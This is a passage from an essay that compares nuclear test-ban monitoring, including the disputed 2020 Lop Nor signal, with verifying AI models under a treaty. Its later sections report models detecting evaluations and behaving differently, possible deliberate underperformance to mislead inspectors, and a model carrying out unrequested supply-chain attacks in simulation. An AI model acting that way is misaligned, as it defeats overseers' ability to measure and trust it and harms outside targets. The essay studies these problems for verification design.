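The software is also unfinished. The IDC is preparing programs for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound analysis that use cross-correlation to compare a new event with earlier ones, and it is improving its ability to calculate moment tensors. The CTBTO sought outside help with these programs in a tender notice, *Provision of Software Engineering and related Seismology Services* (2025).

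National screening has received less public attention. In material for a 2022 meeting, the CTBTO said that a nationally screened bulletin for radionuclides "needs to be developed". No published account appears to describe a state using national screening or paragraph 22(b) in routine operations.

The search for the missing Argentine submarine ARA San Juan gives some idea of what an expert technical analysis would involve. According to the CTBTO (2017), two hydroacoustic stations detected an unusual signal on 15 November 2017, the day the submarine lost contact. The automatic software had not listed an event. Staff searched the recordings by hand, found the signal at stations thousands of kilometres away and calculated that it came from near the submarine's last known position. They also used a seismic station outside the treaty's network to improve the location.

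Two weeks later, the Argentine navy dropped a depth charge in the area for comparison. The charge's signal repeated after 0.45 seconds, which fits the bubble pulse of about 100 kilograms of explosive at a depth of 30 metres. The signal from 15 November repeated after about 0.34 seconds, but an echo from the seabed or the sea surface could have caused that, so the repetition did not prove an explosion. The staff could tell Argentina where to look and that the source was short and sharp, but not exactly what had happened.

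### Why the procedures are unsettled after three decades

The obvious explanation is that the treaty isn't in force. Until it is, the conference that must approve the operational manuals can't meet. The CTBTO's *Operational Manual for Seismological Monitoring and the International Exchange of Seismological Data* (2004) was still a draft at its tenth revision. The IDC's commissioning plan has seven phases, and in 2025 experts were still drafting the acceptance plan for the sixth.

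This can't be the whole explanation, because the IDC has issued the REB for decades under provisional rules. Analysts apply those rules every day, so they quickly learn which ones work. Special requests give them far less practice. North Korea announced all six of its tests, so no government needed an expert technical analysis to discover that a test had taken place.

Special requests are also harder to standardise. The same rules can apply to every event in the REB, but one request may need a moment tensor and another a model of the winds over two continents. If staff chose the methods freely each time, a suspected state could accuse them of choosing whichever gave the worst result. An agreed list of methods protects staff from that accusation, but states then have to agree in advance which methods are reliable enough, and Working Group B's rejection of the P/S ratio for screening shows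 how cautious they can be. States also need rules for ranking requests, because the analysis unit is already overstretched and the ranking determines which requests have to wait.

### A state's own tests on declared models

An AI treaty could include its own version of paragraph 22(b). A state would write evaluation software and send it to the inspecting body. The body would run the software on declared models and return the results, which would count as that state's product.

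This would help governments that don't trust the body's tests. A state could check whether a model follows safety rules in a language that the official tests cover badly, or use its own grader if it suspects the body's grader is too lenient. It wouldn't need a copy of the model, which the developer would almost certainly refuse to provide. Developers would find it harder to train models to pass tests they hadn't seen. Software from several states would also provide independent evidence, which repeated runs of one test can't provide.

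A seismic program at the IDC reads recordings that every state can already obtain, but an evaluation gives a model new tasks, which a capable model may complete. This difference creates the main danger, because a government could submit a "test" prompting the model to write a working attack on a rival's power grid and collect the attack code with its results. It could also collect millions of answers and use them to train its own model.

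The body could reduce this risk by returning only scores. Pass or fail on each of 500 tasks is 500 bits, or about 63 bytes, far too little to contain a useful attack program. But scores alone would not let the state check the grading. It might be better for the body's staff to inspect the software before running it, and for the state's experts to read the transcripts on the body's premises without taking copies. Some governments would still refuse, because a good test of weapons knowledge can contain secrets.

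A state could also write an unfair test to make a foreign developer look dangerous. Labelling the result as that state's product would show that the body doesn't endorse it, but headlines might not mention the label. The body should therefore first run the test on models whose abilities it already knows. If the test reports that a weak model can design a pathogen, the body should return the test to the state.

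An AI testing treaty would need a much more exact limit on states' requests than "reasonable efforts". METR needs about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model. If 40 states each asked for 1,000 runs on each of ten declared models, the testing body would have to carry out 400,000 runs. Giving each state an equal allowance of computing time, which several states could pool, would be fairer than handling requests in the order they arrive.

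Paragraph 22(b) doesn't specify who may see the output, but an AI treaty should. A state that discovered a dangerous ability in a foreign model might keep quiet and exploit it. The scores and a general description of the test should therefore go to every party, as under paragraph 20(c), while the tasks stay secret until the state stops using them.

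## Who decides what an event was, and the dispute over 22 June 2020

If a state asks the IDC to help identify an event, the answer belongs to that state. A similar rule covers the IDC's daily bulletins. Under paragraph 18 of the treaty's protocol, published by the CTBTO, they are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". The IDC can report when and where something shook the ground, but only governments can decide whether it was a nuclear test.

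In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The only measurement it made public was a very weak seismic signal.

### Who judges

Any government can conclude for itself that another has carried out a nuclear test, and say so. Penalties under the treaty require a collective decision by either the Conference of all parties or the Executive Council, a body of 51 states that the Conference would elect.

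Other treaties give their inspectors a larger role in judging compliance. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, point out that IAEA inspectors must report non-compliance to the agency's head, who passes the report to the board. The secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention must tell its council about any doubts over compliance. In both cases states still decide how to respond, but they start from an international body's opinion, whereas the test-ban system gives them measurements and leaves them to judge compliance themselves.

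### From a suspicion to an inspection

The treaty encourages states to talk before requesting an inspection, but doesn't require it. A worried state can ask the other state directly, which must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the head of the secretariat for any relevant information the secretariat holds. Or it can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation, which takes at most 96 hours: 24 to forward the question, 48 for the answer and 24 to send it back. If the answer is still unsatisfactory after a further request, the state can call a meeting of the Council.

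An on-site inspection has a similarly tight schedule:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The secretariat informs the accused state |
| 24 hours | The secretariat informs all other parties |
| 96 hours | The Council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors send a progress report, and continue unless a majority of the Council stops them |
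| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

The request can rest on IMS data, a state's own technical intelligence, or both. According to Chalmers and Wingo, some states wanted to exclude national intelligence but lost that argument in the negotiations. But a government that relies on secret evidence still has to persuade the Council, whose members may not understand or trust what it shows them.

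Approving an inspection takes 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. Seats are divided by region. North America and Western Europe together have ten and Eastern Europe has seven, so even if all 17 supported a request, it would need 13 more votes from other regions.

The inspectors don't give a verdict either. Their report presents factual findings and describes how much access they had, and individual inspectors can attach differing observations. The accused state has 48 hours to comment on a draft. The Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. Decisions on matters of substance normally need two thirds of all members, or 34 votes, so a finding of non-compliance would presumably be harder to obtain than the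 inspection itself. The Conference can then suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures, and either the Council or the Conference can take the case to the United Nations.

Until the treaty enters into force, the Council doesn't exist, no state has to answer within 48 hours, and nobody can demand an inspection. Until then, states have the provisional IMS data, the IDC's bulletins, their own intelligence and ordinary diplomacy.

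### The accusation

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (SOFX, *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting Covert Nuclear Test in 2020*, 2026). He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its explosions. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned any such testing in China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

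Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* identifies the station as PS23, which belongs to the IMS. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion", and ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast.

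China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before making the accusation. The timing gives outsiders a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

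### Two statements from Vienna

Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, responded in a statement on the day of DiNanno's speech (CTBTO, 2026). He referred to reports of possible tests "with yields in the hundreds of tonnes" and said that on 22 June 2020 the network "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test. He added that later, more detailed analyses "have not altered that determination".

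On 17 February, the day of Yeaw's talk, Floyd issued another statement through the CTBTO (2026). He said the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 UTC. He gave approximate coordinates for each and said both were "far below" the level of about 500 tonnes. He added that with this data alone, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events ...".

The two statements are compatible if they use "detect" in different senses. A station can record a signal even if the IDC cannot build an event from it. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that the Norwegian institute NORSAR found that only one station, in Kazakhstan, had recorded the signals. The official bulletin (REB) requires recordings from three primary stations, so these signals could not have entered it, however clear the recording was.

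The 6 February statement was nevertheless stronger than the evidence allowed, because nobody can say that an event was inconsistent with an explosion if its cause can't be assessed. A reader who saw only that statement would reasonably have concluded that nothing had happened near Lop Nor at the time. Floyd also said on 6 February that the IMS could detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more. On 17 February he said instead that it could identify "events consistent with nuclear test explosions" of that size, which is more accurate because the network often detects much smaller events that it can't identify.

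Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO described the events only on 17 February, and suggests that the secretariat and the US government may have been in contact. A simpler possibility is that Floyd's staff had little reason to mention two unidentified signals until somebody asked about that minute. Yeaw had made the magnitude and the station public, and Floyd was answering "further media inquiries" about a "specific time".

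The published coordinates should not be taken too literally. They are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. With only one array, an error of 5 degrees in the wave's direction moves a location 720 kilometres away sideways by:

720 × tan(5°) ≈ 63 kilometres

The two events could therefore have happened in the same place, possibly some distance from both published points. This would have been a serious problem for an inspection, because its area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction and so could not have included both points.

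### What the 500-tonne threshold means

The threshold is approximate. It describes what the network can detect anywhere in the world when an explosion is in close contact with the surrounding rock. The network can detect much smaller explosions near a sensitive array, and it may lose some capability when stations are out of service.

Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below 100 tons to be 90% confident of evading the seismic network. The CTBTO might miss a 300-ton test, but the state could not count on that.

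The signal of June 2020 was well below either figure. If its magnitude of 2.75 is comparable with the 4.1 that the IDC measured for North Korea's 2006 test, the waves were about 22 times weaker (10^1.35). According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes could have produced them. That estimate assumes the event was an explosion and did not take place in a cavity.

### How a cavity hides an explosion

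When a bomb goes off in a tightly filled hole, the pressure crushes and permanently displaces the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large empty chamber, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on them is much lower. If the chamber is large enough, the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, and the waves are far weaker.

The best result on record was in a salt dome, where the explosion looked 70 times smaller than it was. Liang reports this from a 2012 study by the National Academies, which put the likely factor in other rock at 20 to 40. Long, tunnel-like cavities achieve a factor of only about 5 to 10, according to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. Multiplying NORSAR's estimate by these factors gives the size of the explosion that each kind of cavity could have disguised:

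| Where the explosion took place | Reduction | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large chamber in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large chamber in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 tonnes |

A test of several hundred tonnes is therefore physically possible, but only if the chamber performed close to the best that anyone expects. This calculation is not evidence that a test took place, because it could be made for any small earthquake.

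Building such a chamber is a large project. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for one kiloton, so the builders would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock and hide it from satellites. For 100 tonnes at the same depth, the volume would be about a tenth of that. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, so monitors may still detect a seismically quiet test. Nobody has announced a radionuclide detection linked to this event, but the North Korean tests show that the lack of one is only weak evidence that no nuclear test took place.

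Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite or other rock. Salt at the surface of a dry lake bed does not show that there is a thick body of salt at the depth of a test, so the lower decoupling factors for hard rock seem the safer assumption.

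### What independent analysts found

NORSAR found the 09:18 signal on its own and reported that its P waves were strong compared with its S waves. An explosion can produce this pattern, which gives some support to the American claim. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce it too, especially when only one good station recorded the event, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports much the same view from Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work. States refused to use the ratio of P to S waves for screening because it varies by region, and that variation could make an earthquake look like an explosion.

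The pair of signals is also ambiguous. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake* (2026), which reprints part of an article by Richard Stone in *Science*, explains that two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist, examined the US government's published recording. In a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he pointed out that another signal, from a similar direction, arrives about ten seconds before the one the government had lined up with P waves from earthquakes. If these are the CTBTO's two events, the government had lined up the later one. That doesn't fit the lined-up signal being the explosion and the other the collapse, because a collapse comes after the explosion. Gibbons had not yet drawn a conclusion.

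Kitov used waveform cross-correlation to search IMS data from 21 to 23 June for events around Lop Nor that the IDC had missed. Using 76 earlier events as templates, his software found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industrial work. The REB listed only one event in the area during those three days.

His results show that the REB is an unreliable record of small events in this region, where he estimates it is complete only above about magnitude 4. They don't show what happened at 09:18. No analyst has reviewed the 30 events, and Kitov doesn't say whether any of them matches the disputed signal.

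Even a clear failure to find it would have meant little, because at regional distances a template works only for events within several kilometres of the original. If each of the 76 templates covered a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, together they would cover about 4% of the area he searched. The templates also come from events since 2003, and China's last declared test was in 1996, so none comes from a known nuclear explosion at Lop Nor.

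Satellite images were no more conclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible traces. They also found that the US Geological Survey had recorded a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres from the site on 22 June, at 6:38 p.m. local time (10:38 UTC, using China's official time zone). The REB event in Kitov's study has the same time, so it is almost certainly the same earthquake. It happened 80 minutes after the disputed signal, so it cannot explain it.

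A stronger event, of magnitude 4.8, occurred close to the Lop Nor test site in February 2022 and was easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its recordings with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests in the area and found that it looked more like the earthquakes. The methods can evidently settle such a question when there are enough good recordings, but there were not enough in June 2020.

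The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether China conducted a nuclear test. The United States may have better evidence that it hasn't released. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) infers high confidence in the intelligence from the fact that authorised members of Congress have not disputed it. That is a reason not to dismiss the charge, but other governments can't check the intelligence. PISM also considers it possible that American analysts mistook a large conventional explosion, or an experiment that the treaty permits, for a nuclear test.

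### Would a verdict from Vienna have helped?

One reason to keep the finding separate from the verdict is that the IDC depends on states' cooperation. States own the stations and send the data. A government that expected the IDC to rule against it might stop sending recordings, and everyone else would lose them too. The evidence in this dispute came from Kazakhstan's station. The American, Norwegian and CTBTO accounts all agree that it recorded something at 09:18 but differ on what the recording means.

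Deciding whether an event broke the treaty also takes more than seismology. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The United States holds that any self-sustaining chain reaction breaks the ban, and Liang describes this as the negotiators' shared understanding. A safety experiment might briefly start such a reaction by accident. Chalmers and Wingo expect that states may treat such a violation differently from a deliberate weapons test. Seismometers can't measure intention, and a scientific office would be badly placed to decide how much it matters.

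One objection is that this leaves disputes open. The United States says there was a test and China denies it, and a small country with no seismologists has no impartial body to tell it which to believe. An accuser can cite secret intelligence without having to prove its claim. The lack of a ruling matters if the accusation becomes a reason to resume testing.

However, a ruling from the IDC would not have settled this dispute. With a signal from one station, the IDC could honestly have said only that the cause was unknown, as Floyd did on 17 February. An inspection was needed, or at least an obligation on China to answer questions within 48 hours. Osugi adds that states could prevent suspicion by announcing large chemical explosions in advance, but the threshold he mentions is 300 tonnes, and a chemical blast of the size NORSAR estimated would have been far too small to require notice.

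An inspection would have had to come quickly to detect any radioactive xenon, which would have decayed long before February 2026. Other fission products from a nuclear explosion would remain underground for decades. The treaty allows drilling if a majority of the Council agrees, but the inspectors would need to know where to drill.

The objection applies more strongly to how the CTBTO reported its findings. An organisation that leaves the verdict to states owes them a full account of what it recorded, including signals too weak to classify. On 6 February it gave something close to a verdict and left out the signals. It would have done better to publish a single statement with the time, the station, the uncertainty in the location and the reasons no conclusion was possible.

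### AI developers rule on their own models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models usually make both the finding and the verdict themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for cyberattacks called "Critical". On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach this level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

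Anthropic reached the opposite result on a different danger, judging that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, known as CB-2. In the same June 2026 system card, which covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model can help a capable group without enabling a new kind of weapon. But the line between the two is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether its own model had crossed it.

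A developer that judges its own model can rule against itself, as OpenAI did, but outsiders can't easily tell a careful ruling from a convenient one. The equivalent in nuclear monitoring would be a suspected state that ran the stations, wrote the screening criteria and cast the only vote on whether it had broken the rules. The state would also have decided beforehand what should happen if it had, just as OpenAI chose the restrictions on Astra that resulted from its "Critical" ruling.

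Outside testers do supply some findings. On 28 September, The Next Web reported results from the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulation, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Like an IDC bulletin, these results describe what happened without judging it. But each government that receives an IDC bulletin can make its own judgement, whereas the judgement on Astra was OpenAI's to make.

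## Where testing an AI model differs from monitoring for explosions

A treaty could give governments the judgement that OpenAI made about Astra, with an international body supplying the test results. The data centre in Vienna is the obvious precedent, because governments that distrust one another have relied on its bulletins for decades. But it supports the idea only if testing AI models resembles monitoring for explosions in the ways that matter. The argument needs these premises:

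1. The evidence reaches the monitor without the suspect's help.
2. The thing being measured does not react to the measurement.
3. The result does not depend on how the monitor sets up the measurement.
4. Every state can have the raw data.
5. The treaty forbids a defined event.
6. The monitor can take a decade to change its methods.
7. The measurement itself does no harm.

All seven are at least roughly true of nuclear explosions, but none is fully true of AI models. Some of these gaps matter more than others, and a few may be fixable.

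### Getting access to the evidence

Seismic waves from North Korea's tests reached stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia without North Korea's permission. An AI model sends out no such signal, so anyone who wants to test it needs the developer's cooperation, and so far developers have mostly set the terms of testing.

In November 2026 the research lab Transluce agreed to spend six weeks assessing some of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which check whether its models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on every request for further access. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control of its report and will state which requests OpenAI refused. These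 are useful safeguards, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's permission for further access, whereas states have a legal right to the nuclear network's data.

A treaty could make access to declared models a legal duty, but that would not reveal undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that developers produced their declared models and outputs as they claim
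- checking test results and other required properties of those models
- checking that known data centres did no undeclared work
- checking that nobody has a hidden data centre.

A body that only tests declared models would do the second task and depend on somebody else for the others.

The best reply is that training a powerful model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Using public sources, Epoch AI located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 78% to the companies that own them. A determined search would find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites. But hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. If they were similar to H100s,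 somebody could spread 900,000 of them over 100 buildings, each using just under 10 megawatts.

How serious this is depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as this number falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. The test-ban network has become more sensitive while its target stayed the same, but AI monitors may have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A partial remedy is to track every new chip from the factory, so that monitors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

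Researchers have also proposed ways to check data centres that inspectors already know about. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspector records a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The proposal does not cover hidden centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including some for detecting covert projects.

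Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soonest. They expect states could get around checks based on chips and sensors until the technology improves substantially.

### Models that recognise tests

An underground explosion produces the same waves whether or not anybody records them, but AI models can often detect that they are being tested, and this can affect their behaviour.

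*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five closed questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a model would score a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older models.

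The test transcripts included a larger share of ordinary chats than the real ones did, which might have given the models a clue. But labelling every chat a test would have scored only about 0.60, so the models must have used other clues too.

Inspectors can't assume that a model that never mentions a test has failed to recognise it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. In every one, a simple statistical probe of the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed the test.

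It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models OpenAI studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that models behave well only when they think somebody is watching.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) ("OpenAI admitted that its AI models detect when they are being evaluated") gives the details. The test checked whether a model heeds warnings it meets during a task. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, and they depended on what the model thought the test was for:

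| What the model thought the test measured | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Heeding warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions planted in the task (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that expects planted instructions may well mistake a genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately and covered only six models, but it suggests that a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

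Nuclear testers also try to deceive monitors, for example by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But even the most successful decoupling on record made an explosion look only 70 times smaller. Underperformance on an AI test has no such limit, because a model that can solve every task can also fail them all.

An AI model might hide its abilities without human help, which a nuclear explosion can't do. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers that people could instruct a model to underperform, or that the model could choose to do so. In the second case, an honest developer could unknowingly submit a model that misleads the inspectors.

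More realistic tests would help, and Anthropic has based some scenarios on real internal transcripts. But according to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that small inconsistencies can expose even a simulation built from real conversations, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

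Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method is promising, but inspectors would need access to the model's internals, and success on a model trained for the experiment doesn't show that it would work on one that learned to deceive on its own.

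Telling the model the test's purpose is easier, but then the test measures whether the model can heed a warning, not whether it usually does. If no method works, inspectors can decline to give a result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined because the model frequently said it was being tested.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Each score came from a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its task and controls what information the model can keep from one step to the next.

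With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
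| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored much higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. If a treaty had set a limit of 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra exceeded it.

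OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that such settings can have a very large effect.

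The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. Several news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

The problem also occurs outside puzzle games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test with one harness and 55.4% with another. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 2- to 4-point improvements that researchers often present as progress. A different harness can also change which models rank highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that rankings from different harnesses agreed well on one set of tasks and hardly at all on another.

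An AI model's score depends partly on the harness, the software used to run the model during a test. Explosions present a similar problem, since the same charge produces a larger magnitude in water than on the ground. Seismologists deal with this by agreeing on standard formulas, and an AI testing body could likewise agree on a standard harness. That would make comparisons between models fair, and ARC Prize uses its own harness for this purpose.

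Testing a model with one harness wouldn't show how dangerous the model is, because someone who wants to misuse it can choose whichever harness works best. Better harnesses may also appear after the test. An explosion's force can't increase once it is over, but a model's useful abilities can grow for years while its weights stay the same. The testing body should therefore treat any score as a minimum and repeat the important tests when better harnesses become available.

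### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Even a reliable score is useless if the developer submits one model for testing and releases another. The usual proposal is for inspectors to record a *hash* of the tested weights and later compare it with the hash of the weights in use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash.

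A dishonest developer could simply report the old hash, so somebody has to be able to trust the computer that calculates it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware, which runs approved software in a protected area and signs the results with a key that never leaves it. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The hardware proves that it has started the approved software.
2. It loads the model, makes a compressed copy and publishes a signed statement linking the two.
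3. It tests the compressed copy and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When the developer deploys the full model, secure hardware checks its hash and refuses to continue if it doesn't match.
5. Each answer to a user can then come with evidence linking it to the tested model and the result.

The result applies only to the compressed copy, which may behave slightly differently from the full model. Inspectors could avoid this by testing the full model on suitable hardware. The extra computation for the checks seems manageable, because the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) calculates the hash only once, at start-up, and can cover a batch of answers with a single signature.

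Trust in the hardware is the harder problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the method does not protect against a provider that controls the whole signing process, as a government that made its own chips might. Baker and colleagues report that some secure features are already common in AI chips, but that using them for verification still involves unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

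Cryptography could replace some of that trust. In the scheme described in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a developer publishes a *commitment*:

commitment = Commit(model, random number)

The commitment reveals nothing about the model, but the developer can't later claim that it was made for a different model. For each answer, the developer supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. In the workflow described, the developer sees the test data before committing, so it could first train the model to pass. An inspecting body should require the commitment before revealing any tasks.

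None of these methods can prove that a developer has no second, secret model, or control what customers do with an approved one. The scheme in *Referential Security* would record the developer's own settings as well as the weights, which is worthwhile because settings affected Astra's score. But a customer can still build a better harness around the approved model.

### Transcripts that some states can't see

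A seismic recording of a nuclear test doesn't help anyone build a bomb, but a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a dangerous pathogen is a set of instructions. The inspecting body therefore couldn't send such a transcript to every government.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A model's written reasoning can help competitors, so companies often hide it. In the runs that gave Astra its highest score, the model's reasoning passed from one step to the next in a form ARC Prize couldn't read. Transluce will see such reasoning during its six weeks at OpenAI, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information from the published report.

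Most transcripts are probably harmless to share. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 game recordings and reasoning traces from two earlier models, and its analysis package is public. An inspecting body could be equally open about many of its tests. But states would most want to check the transcripts behind a finding that a model is dangerous, and those are the hardest to share. A state whose developer faces restrictions would then have to accept the finding without seeing all the evidence. At the data centre in Vienna, no state has to do this with the network's data.

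Hashes can solve a small part of this problem. Suppose the body has four transcripts, A, B, C and D. On the day of the test it publishes a single code:

root = H(H(A, B), H(C, D))

Here H is the hash function. If A and B are too dangerous to share, the body gives a state transcripts C and D and the hash H(A, B). The state can recalculate the root and confirm that nobody has changed C or D since the test. The body also can't replace A or B later without anyone noticing. *Trusted Model Environment* uses the same technique to keep different users' data private.

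This protects the record against tampering but doesn't show whether the body judged A and B correctly. To check that, experts from the doubting state would need to read A and B under supervision or run their own analysis on a computer that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues list building such computers among the remaining tasks.

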